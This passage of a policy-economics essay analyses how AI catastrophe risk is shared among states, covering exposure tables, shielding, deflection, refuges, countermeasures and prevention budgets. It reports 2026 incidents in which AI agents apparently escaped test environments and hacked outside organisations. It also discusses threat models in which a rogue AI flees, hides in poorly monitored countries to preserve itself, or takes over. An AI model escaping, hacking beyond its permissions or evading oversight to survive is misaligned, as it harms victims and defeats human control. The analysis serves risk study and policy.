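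This is a good argument against putting nearly all the probability on extinction, but a weaker one for excludability. Barak argues for the survival of humanity, not of any particular country, and he accepts that a misaligned superintelligence could cause massive harm. He moves probability from the top level of severity to the middle ones, where exposure varies. Who escapes would then depend on what the defending systems protect. If they hunt down a rogue system wherever it goes, they protect everyone, including states that have no such systems, but if they guard only their owners' networks, other states are left unprotected.

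Barak's argument also requires the defenders to stay aligned when the attacker does not. One reader objected under the post that the number of people a single malicious person can kill has grown with technology, and that superintelligence might increase it sharply. I think the main problem for his argument is that developers may build attackers and defenders by the same methods, so a flaw in one could be a flaw in all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the related concern that when essential institutions depend on the same models, they may fail together instead of one at a time.

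Sienicki and Sienicki set out what an argument that misaligned AI would lead to extinction has to establish. They give no probabilities and do not try to show that extinction is unlikely. In the typical case, a dangerous process has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, efforts to preserve or rebuild fail too, and the result is permanent. Each of these six transitions needs its own evidence, and the sequence can stop at any of them.

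The conclusion depends heavily on the odds at each step. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous one had, a dangerous process would reach the end about 1.6 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, it would do so about 74 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reasonable argument for the higher odds, which is that a system able to defeat every attempt to stop it could probably defeat attempts to rebuild too. Barak argues for lower odds because other powerful systems would be resisting at every step.

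A failure that stops short of extinction can still be beyond rescue, though. Permanent disempowerment skips most of these steps because it needs no catastrophe, and no state can fully escape it either. Only failures that stop at the first three levels support the case for excludability.

### Expected exposure for two states

A state's expected exposure brings the levels together. Suppose that people have lost control of a system, and let *q*₁ to *q*₅ be the probabilities that the failure ends at each of the five levels, so that they add up to 1. If *e*ᵢₖ is state *i*'s exposure at level *k*, its expected exposure is

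*q*₁*e*ᵢ₁ + *q*₂*e*ᵢ₂ + *q*₃*e*ᵢ₃ + *q*₄*e*ᵢ₄ + *q*₅*e*ᵢ₅.

The two states and the numbers below are invented. State A runs its banks, power grid and army on AI, while State B is remote and uses little AI. For a disaster in one country, each state's exposure is an average over the places where the disaster might strike.

| Level | A's exposure | B's exposure | Probability if most failures stay small | Probability if most failures go to the top |
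|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | 0.01 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Disaster in one country | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Global catastrophe with many survivors | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Permanent loss of human control | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Extinction | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| **Expected exposure** | | | **A 0.163, B 0.074** | **A 0.821, B 0.772** |

State A's expected exposure is more than twice B's if most failures stay small, but only 6 per cent higher if most reach the highest level of severity. Each state's exposure at any given level is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely each level is. Formal models of AI races that assign every player the same loss in a disaster come close to assuming the second set of probabilities.

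The shift also changes what safety is worth. Suppose each state could lose at most 800, as in the earlier example of unequal exposure, and a measure that costs 10 makes loss of control one percentage point less likely. If most failures are small, the measure is worth 1.3 to A and 0.6 to B, which together is less than it costs. If most are large, it is worth 6.6 to A and 6.2 to B, which together is more than it costs, but neither state would pay for it alone. Expecting mostly large failures therefore gives the two states nearly equal stakes, but it also gives each a reason to wait for the other to pay.

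Probabilities much less extreme than these can still matter. Starting from the mostly small failures, move ten percentage points from contained incidents to extinction. A's expected exposure rises to 0.262 and B's to 0.174. The gap between them hardly moves, but most of B's expected loss now comes from the one level at which its remoteness is useless. (B could also spend money to lower its exposure at the other levels.)

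The result depends on values as well as forecasts. The exposures above treat a global catastrophe as 60 per cent as bad for A as extinction. A government that cared about all future generations might consider extinction vastly worse, because those generations could still exist if people recovered from a catastrophe. If it divided the exposures at the first three levels by 100, A's and B's expected exposures would be nearly equal, at 0.048 and 0.044, even if most failures stayed small. Two governments that agreed on every probability could therefore disagree about how evenly they share the risk if only one of them gave this much weight to future generations.

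### The incidents of 2026

A 2026 incident provides evidence about the lowest level of severity. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. In the state's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents carried out a coordinated attack that lasted about two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

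Anthropic and Google have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google later confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test by the security firm Irregular. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that somebody had apparently set up the test wrongly and that Gemini reportedly took no information.

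TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google's breaches came before OpenAI's, but that Google kept them quiet for months. A breach can help protect the next victim only if someone discloses it. If Google had published the details in May, OpenAI might have examined its own testing environment more closely. But it might not have, since California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

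Some of the victims were not companies. In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. If the last allegation is correct, even a small failure in a company's test can reach a foreign government. "Contained" describes how soon people stop an incident, and the incident can affect other countries before then.

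### Who was harmed and who paid

The direct harm fell on a few organisations, and most states suffered none. The victim of a break-in usually bears the first burden, because it has to find the intruder, close the gap and check what is missing. In July, Hugging Face even had to tell OpenAI what OpenAI's own agents were doing. OpenAI hoped to learn from the evaluation, but it left another company to deal with some of the consequences.

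California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, tries to shift that cost back to OpenAI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and make it give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. It calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. This is close to what economists call a public bad, and it lets California sue over a danger to everyone even though the attack's direct victim was one company.

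According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the problem is that common, it is a reason to charge the other developers too, rather than none of them.

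Penalties change what a developer gains from taking a risk. In the earlier example, a hasty step brought 5 to the state that took it and did 4 of harm to each of two states. If a court made that state pay for the other's loss as well, its gain of 1 would become a loss of 3. The victim may not receive that money, because civil penalties go to the government. An injunction only changes what a company does next. A separate suit by a public-interest law group seeks to hold OpenAI liable for the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A coalition of attorneys general has asked for information. Pennsylvania's attorney general warns in his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the consequences of such releases can reach "far beyond the companies developing them".

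The European Union may add a second set of penalties. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, and that it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Despite these powers, the Commission had to ask both companies whether the breaches hit any organisations based in the EU.

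The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during tests. A broad reading of the exemption would leave outsiders bearing the risk from those tests, which is especially high if, as California alleges, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models. The lawsuits are undecided and the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies, so neither has yet shifted any of the burden from outsiders to the companies.

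### From small escapes to large ones

Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites the year's break-outs in arguing that the United States and China should make AI safety a shared priority. That may be the right policy, but the incidents don't establish that the two countries share the harm. A Chinese official could see them as American companies endangering mostly other people's servers, far from China.

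The incidents bear on the first steps in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence. AI systems have escaped from tests and affected outsiders, and developers have been slow to notice. But people stopped the attack on Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence of what happens when nobody can. More contained incidents would not settle the question, because people would have stopped those too.

Yudkowsky and Soares would expect developers to lose control of their systems, as happened here on a small scale. Barak would expect the rest of the world to cope, and so far it has. But hundreds of agents from one developer allegedly worked together on the attack, which should worry him because his argument depends on powerful systems holding one another back. A rival developer's systems might behave differently, though.

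The legal response doesn't carry over to the higher levels either. A fine of 3 per cent of sales may be large compared with the damage from a break-in, but a disaster that disabled a country's power grid could cost more than the company responsible is worth. There might be no court able to collect a fine after a global catastrophe, and nobody would be left to pay or receive one after human extinction.

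## How a state could keep the harm away or push it onto others

Courts may be unable to collect compensation after a large disaster, so a state has reason to protect itself in advance. It can pay for prevention, which makes a disaster less likely for everyone, or for shielding, which reduces only its own exposure. Suppose a fully exposed state would lose 800 in a disaster that has a 10 per cent chance of happening, an expected loss of 80. For 10, it can lower that chance by one percentage point, which saves it 8. For the same price, it can buy a shield that cuts its exposure to a quarter, which saves it 60. Once it buys the shield, the same prevention would save it only 2, although the benefit to everyone else is unchanged.

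The comparison changes if the shield can't protect against extinction. If half of all disasters would end in extinction, the same shield saves 30 instead of 60, and prevention is still worth 5 once the state has the shield.

### Dikes and windmills

Climate economists have studied this choice in detail. A windmill that replaces a coal plant slows warming for the whole world, while a dike keeps the sea out of one country. *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game* (Borrero and Rubio, 2021) treats cutting emissions as an international public good and adaptation as a national one. *Dikes Versus Windmills* (Barrett, 2020) models countries that choose both whether to cut emissions and whether to adapt. Barrett doesn't claim that the model solves the problem. He thinks the problem is now less about how far to cut emissions than about how sovereign states can reach and enforce an agreement.

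A dike gives a country less reason to sign a treaty if no other country has one, but not necessarily if they all do. Suppose each of ten identical states can make an effort at prevention that costs it 9 and is worth 4 to every state, itself included. Treaty members act only if they gain as a group, and any state may leave. Two members would each get 8 at a cost of 9, so they do nothing. Three would each get 12, a net gain of 3. If one of the three left, the other two would stop acting and the one that left would lose its gain, so all three stay. A fourth state would gain 7 by joining but 12 by staying out, so it doesn't join.

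Now give every state a shield, ignoring its price, so that each effort is worth less to all of them.

| Value of one effort to each state | States that sign | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no shield) | 3 | 93 | 310 |
| 2 | 5 | 55 | 110 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | None | 0 | A loss of 10 |

As shielding improves, the treaty at first grows, because more states must join before it benefits its members. But all ten states sign only when they have almost nothing left to gain from it, and if shielding is slightly better than that, none of them sign.

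More elaborate models give different results on how much adaptation helps cooperation. *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game* (Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques, 2016) shows that adaptation can lead to larger agreements that countries have no incentive to leave. But Borrero and Rubio find that, with a hundred countries, a treaty covering all of them holds only if adaptation removes about 99.96 per cent of the damage from each extra unit of emissions. Otherwise three countries sign, or at most six if the treaty covers adaptation alone. They also describe a 2008 model by Barrett in which some poor countries cannot adapt. In that model, adaptation improved the prospects for cooperation, but apparently not by much when the potential gains were large.

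These results depend on many countries being able to contribute to prevention. With AI, the states best able to shield themselves may be the few that build the most powerful systems. If one of them loses interest in prevention, other states may be unable to replace its effort.

A shield can also make a state more reckless. In Borrero and Rubio's model, countries choose their adaptation before their emissions, so one country's adaptation can harm others by changing how much it emits. Similarly, a state might consider a hasty step in AI development that would bring it a benefit of 5 but cause expected harm of 6 to itself and 6 to its neighbour. The state would hold back if it had no shield. But a shield that blocked three quarters of the harm to the state would reduce its loss to 1.5, giving it a net gain of 3.5, while the neighbour would still lose 6.

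But protection is not always private. *Climate Adaptation Law* (Banda, 2019) argues that good adaptation is itself a public good because everyone is better off in a resilient community. For instance, a hardened power grid protects every household connected to it, including those that opposed the expense. People within a country can therefore free ride on its protection even when foreigners are excluded. Some countries also can't afford to protect themselves. *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties* (Barrett, 2008) argues that many states can adapt on their own and that the rest must get help.

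### Cutting networks and keeping systems offline

A state could disconnect itself from foreign networks in an emergency. Vermeer (2025) describes one way to do this in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the think tank RAND. Large networks constantly exchange announcements of which internet addresses they can reach. If the US government forced all the main American backbone providers to withdraw their announcements at once, it might cut the country off from the rest of the internet.

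Cutting a country off from the global internet would be most useful against a disaster in another country, provided the government acted before copies of the AI arrived. It would do nothing about copies already inside the border, and a capable system might still get through by satellite or private links. The country would also lose much of its foreign trade and its access to services that run abroad.

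Keeping vital systems offline from the start avoids that race. A water company could run its pumps from controls with no outside connection and train its staff to work them by hand. Such measures could help in anything from a contained incident to a global catastrophe, though they would not restore lost imports or stop a physical attack. The company would also go without remote repairs and some automation every year, even if no disaster happens. Vermeer leaves local measures such as dividing up networks out of his analysis, though he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy.

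The most ambitious way for a state to keep the harm away is to harden its infrastructure so thoroughly that even a superintelligence could not damage it. According to the forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, stopping such a system when it tries to do harm would remove the existential danger from misaligned AI, from a rogue state or company that used an obedient AI to seize power, and from powerful models that anyone can download. But the post's optimism is based on a RAND paper about protecting American infrastructure, and protecting only that would leave a superintelligence free to gather resources elsewhere.

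National resilience appeals to governments because they can start on it without a treaty. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience a core part of competing with other countries. Both proposals would lower American exposure but, as with the dikes, they could also weaken Washington's incentive to make a disaster less likely.

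### Refuges

A refuge protects people instead of infrastructure. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building one as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover in ways that people outside could not. He thinks most proposed catastrophes do not meet all three conditions. He counts runaway AI among the "overkill" cases, since a hostile force that powerful could probably kill anyone who survived its first attack.

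Turchin and Green's *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* also classes malicious superintelligence as always overkill. But they think a submarine could outlast a cruder failure, in which a computer virus turned military drones and household robots against people until the machines ran out of power. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, they suggest that a hostile AI might leave small, remote groups alone if they posed no immediate threat, because hunting them down would take too many resources, although it could still go after them later.

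They estimate that converting one old submarine would cost up to about $1 billion and make room for 100 to 300 people, or $3 million to $10 million a place. An Ohio-class submarine could carry five years of supplies for its crew of 155 if food and equipment replaced its missiles. A fleet of ten specially designed vessels would cost around $100 billion. Even then, they put the chance that submarine refuges would secure humanity's survival at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the disaster.

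A country of 10 million people that saves 300 of them is hardly protected, because its exposure remains almost exactly 1. Swiss bunkers come closer to protecting a nation. Beckstead cites reports that they have room for the entire population and hold food for four and a half months. That might get the country through a short global catastrophe, but not through a permanent loss of human control.

### Turning an attacker towards someone else

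Some defences protect one victim by shifting the harm to another. A burglar who finds a locked door, for example, may rob the house next door instead. Economists call a harm a "transferable externality" if its victim can pass it on to someone else. Bird analysed such harms in 1987, and Shaw and Shaw later developed the idea, which builds on William Baumol and Wallace Oates's distinction between rivalrous and non-rivalrous harms. Only a rivalrous harm, such as a shipload of toxic waste, can move from one victim to another.

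Suppose a rogue AI will attack one of two states, A or B, and do 80 units of damage. It chooses the less protected state, or picks at random if both are equally protected. A barrier costs 10 units. The table gives each state's expected loss, with A's first.

| | B has a barrier | B has no barrier |
|---|---|---|
| **A has a barrier** | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| **A has no barrier** | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

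Each state does better with a barrier, whatever the other does, so both buy one. The attack then falls at random, as it would have without barriers, and each state has wasted 10. States spend too little on prevention but too much on deflection. An authority could stop the overspending by charging A for the extra 40 of expected harm that its barrier would impose on B, but no such authority exists between states.

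The same spending would be well worth it if the AI gave up when it found both states protected, because each state would then lose only the price of its barrier. The result therefore depends on whether the AI is certain to succeed somewhere.

An AI is most likely to move elsewhere if it can find what it needs in many places. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, another forum post, considers a system that thinks designing its own successor is too risky, because the successor might not share its goals. It may therefore decide to flee and secure its own existence. Such a system needs computers to run on and needs to go unnoticed, so it has little reason to choose a well-guarded data centre in Virginia if a neglected one abroad will do. Good monitoring in one country would then push copies into countries with poor monitoring.

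Deflection is less likely if the AI is seeking something only one victim has, such as a particular company's secrets. Deflection is also only temporary if the AI is trying to acquire as many resources as possible, because the AI will return to the stronger targets once it has exhausted the weaker ones. It might use computers taken from the weaker state to break through the stronger state's barrier.

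An AI trying to avoid being shut down might hide, in which case it will prefer places where the authorities are weak. If it instead attacks whoever could shut it down, it will go after the most capable states first, so a strong defence might attract it. Turchin and Green's remote islanders would be safe because they could do nothing to stop it.

### The bomber at Thule

A developer can also endanger other people without deflecting harm onto them, by taking risks that reach them. One reassuring argument is that developers will prevent accidents because they suffer from them too. People avoid aeroplanes they think are too dangerous, so unsafe planes find few customers. Similarly, the more dangerous an AI system is to its owner, the less the owner will want to use it and the more the owner will spend on making it safe. On this view, accidents would make the world much worse only if they mainly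 harmed outsiders.

Nuclear weapons show how that can happen. During the Cold War, the United States kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. American planners accepted a higher risk of accidents in return for this readiness. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. The crash caused no nuclear explosion, but it scattered radioactive material over the ice. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want safer arrangements, but it could not redesign the American deterrent, and its public policy against nuclear weapons on its territory had not kept the bomber away.

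The reassuring argument is partly right about this case. The United States had an interest in avoiding such accidents, and it later came to rely on missiles and submarines instead of bombers on constant airborne alert. But it had time to make this change because none of the accidents destroyed the country. An irreversible loss of control would leave no time to improve the design.

Self-interest fails badly only when a technology offers its owner large benefits at little personal risk, exposes others to a large risk, and becomes safer slowly. Weapons fit this description unusually well. Ordinary AI products fit it less well, especially if they fail gradually and their users notice. An AI system expected to give its owner a decisive military advantage would be much more like the bomber.

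Even a developer that would suffer as much as anyone else is like a herder on an open pasture, because it keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the harm. If a disaster would harm ten states equally, the state that takes the risk has only a tenth as much reason to be careful as all ten have together.

### Countermeasures that hurt everyone

A state that escapes a rogue AI might still suffer from another government's attempt to stop it. Vermeer considers three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and on a global scale: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. He assumes an extreme case, where the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government.

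The easiest way to disrupt the internet might be through the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all 13 went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored copies had expired. People would struggle to reach websites, but an AI could keep using the numerical addresses. Vermeer considers physical disconnection more robust but infeasible globally, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic but not stop all of it.

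Any of these measures would interrupt payments, public safety and industrial controls around the world. A remote country that the AI had never touched would have no vote on the decision and could not opt out of its effects. Its best protection would be to have kept its vital systems offline, which would help against both the AI and the countermeasure.

Attacking data centres with nuclear electromagnetic pulses would be worse. A detonation at the right height creates a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. Buildings might shield the data centres, while damage to power grids would hurt the people trying to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on exercises where participants advised the US president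 during a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It likewise identifies working out who or what was responsible as a key need in shaping the international response.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably not work reliably against an AI that had spread around the world, so prevention is imperative. He also recommends planning with other countries beforehand, so that governments could act together locally instead of leaving one of them to try something drastic. A country with good defenses of its own still has a strong reason to keep funding prevention, since those defenses may not protect it from the effects of another country's drastic action.

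### Would a leader share its defensive AI?

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more promising, though still speculative. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would track down copies of the rogue system and delete them. The defenders could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. If the hunter worked, it could contain a disaster in one country or limit a global catastrophe. But it may be too weak to win if people restrict it enough to control it, and without those restrictions it could become a second rogue AI.

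Only a state or company near the frontier of AI development is likely to have such a tool, and it would have to decide whom to protect. The software is non-rivalrous, but in a worldwide emergency there might not be enough computing power to run it for everyone. The owner can deny others the software or the computing power, so it could offer protection as a club good, in return for money, military bases or support in a dispute.

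A leading state could charge for protection only if its threat to withhold protection were believable. Suppose protecting a smaller country costs the leader 3 and is worth 40 to that country. If an attack would stay inside the smaller country, the leader loses nothing by refusing to protect it and can demand almost the full 40. But if a rogue AI could use that country's computers to attack the leader, causing it an expected loss of 5, the leader would rather pay the 3 itself. Knowing this, the smaller country can refuse to pay.

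Leaders are therefore most likely to sell protection against harms that stop at the border, and to share it when the harm would spread to them. But sharing carries risks for both sides. A hunter/killer AI needs advanced abilities to break into computers and stay there, so a government that accepted one would be letting a foreign power's hacking tool into its networks. The leader would risk a rival copying the tool and using it to attack. Both might prefer that the leader run the defence remotely, which would also let the leader switch it off.

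## Who gains from the risk and who pays to reduce it

A leader that can sell protection profits from a dangerous world, and it can profit far more from the technology that makes it dangerous. Frontier AI earns money for its developers, gives their governments better weapons and intelligence, and creates influence over countries that depend on foreign models and chips. The technology's owner can exclude everyone else from these gains. If the same work also makes a loss of control more likely, the private gain and the public bad are joint products.

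### Who collects the gains

Only a few countries and companies can collect these gains. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That year the United States produced 50 notable AI models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Britain, Canada and France produced one each, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies built more than 90 per cent of the year's notable models, and three of them (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) built 42 of the 95.

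The money is even more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much. According to The Next Web (2026), private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the American lead in model performance is less than three percentage points. The ability to build powerful systems has therefore spread further than the earnings, so a country can add to the danger while earning fairly little from AI.

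The people who decide how fast to develop AI bear a tiny share of the possible loss. US government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees takes a step that raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The employees' own expected loss is ten lives, or $100 million, which is about a thousandth of what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn in a year. The expected loss to Americans is 340,000 lives. The employees may well care about strangers, but the company's accounts don't include strangers' losses.

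The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) has calculated how much risk the gains from AI would justify if everyone shared them. He imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everybody. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, people should accept a 33 per cent risk. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the limit falls to 2 per cent or less, because people who are already rich would prefer more years of life to more consumption. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent.

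Jones's limits apply to one representative person, who receives the whole gain and bears the whole risk. No government is in that position. About 96 per cent of people live outside the United States, and an American government that accepted a 2 per cent risk in return for faster growth at home would be accepting it for all of them. They might eventually share in a cure for cancer, but they would not share in an American military advantage, because its value depends on other countries not having it.

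### What restraint costs

What a state loses by holding back depends on its position. A leading state gives up part of its lead. A developer that had stopped improving its models in January 2026 would probably have missed most of that year's revenue growth and lost customers to rivals.

A limit on AI that applies equally to all states can burden some far more than others. If states agreed on a ceiling for the capability of AI systems, the leader would have to wait there while the others caught up, so it would bear most of the burden. If they instead froze every state's stock of chips, the United States would keep about seven times as much computing power as China. China would then bear more of the burden, because it would give up its chance to catch up.

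States without frontier developers have no lead to lose, but they could lose access to foreign models or pay more for them, and grow more slowly as a result. These states would do best under rules that restrict the training of the most powerful systems and leave ordinary uses alone. Some may not stay in this position, since Stanford HAI reports that more governments are pursuing "sovereign AI" strategies, which aim to build and run AI nationally.

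Restraint is also harder to organise than research. In the opening chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) distinguishes groups that welcome every new member from groups that want as few as possible. Firms that lobby for lower taxes welcome any firm that joins them, and a firm that stays out doesn't reduce what the others gain. But when the same firms cut output to raise prices, a single outsider can take the whole benefit by expanding its sales, so nearly all of them have to take part.

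States that fund safety research together are like the firms lobbying over taxes, but states that hold back from building powerful systems are more like the firms fixing prices. A state that refuses to hold back can take the markets and the military advantage that the others have given up. Olson adds that when a group needs every member to take part, each can demand a larger share of the gains in return for joining, which makes any agreement less likely.

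### Would one large state pay for everyone?

A group can sometimes get a public good despite free riding. Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to make paying its full cost worthwhile. The others then benefit without contributing, and nobody needs to negotiate.

The United States might be such a member. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that all 340 million Americans die saves 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life. In a country of 5 million people, the same reduction saves 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion. If either country is less exposed to the risk, the value to it falls in proportion.

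| Value of a cut of 0.1 percentage points | Exposure of 1 | Exposure of one half | Exposure of one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of 340 million people | $3.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $850 billion |
| State of 5 million people | $50 billion | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |

Suppose the measure that achieves this costs $400 billion. The large state should buy it alone unless its exposure is below about 0.12. The small state should never buy it alone, because it would take eight fully exposed states of that size to cover the cost. So if the measure works, even a large state with quite good defences of its own would have reason to pay for everyone's safety.

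The $10 million figure suits only rich countries, because it reflects what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, which depends on what they earn. If Indians would pay a tenth as much as Americans, the same cut in risk would be worth $1.4 trillion to India, less than half the American figure even though India has about four times as many people. That would still be enough to justify India paying the $400 billion by itself.

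A group may fail to provide the good even if several members could each afford it alone. Olson admits that each might refuse to pay in the mistaken belief that another will, though he thinks they are unlikely to keep making this mistake forever. But making it once could be enough to allow an irreversible loss of control.

### What prevention is worth to Americans

Shulman and Thornley make the American calculation more carefully in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They ask whether the kind of cost-benefit analysis US agencies already apply to road safety would justify much more spending to prevent catastrophes, without any appeal to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States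 less than $400 billion over ten years.

They estimate that the package would make a global catastrophe at least 0.1 percentage points less likely over the decade. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if everyone is equally at risk, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and receives the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

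Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. The benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, with a reduction of 0.5 percentage points (which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate), a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that might, for all we know, be ours, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. However, on their cautious figures, the package would still break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.06 percentage points.

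Their result is also limited evidence about AI, because most of the package would go on preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. That $10 billion would pay for itself even if it had only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. I find that easy to believe, but it supports only a modest budget and doesn't show that a government should pay the far larger cost of holding back its own industry.

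The 5 in 9 chance plays the same role as exposure. If Americans could shield themselves well enough that only a third of them would die in a global catastrophe, the package would be worth about $390 billion on the cautious figures, slightly less than it costs. The conclusion holds on the more generous assumptions, but on the cautious ones it depends on Americans being unable to protect themselves this well.

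### How much to spend against AI alone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the risk from AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than average income. How much is worth spending then depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

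In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and spending on safety. If the person spends *x*, the probability of extinction is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how well the money works. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, so the person goes on spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

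Jones's central case has a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the runs, it was at least 1 per cent, or about $290 billion a year for the United States. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting a future population the size of today's raises the average to 18.4 per cent.

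In a third of the runs, though, the best amount was zero. Spending is worthwhile only if, approximately,

ξ × *T* × *W* > 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the central case, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the original risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3, and the person should spend nothing.

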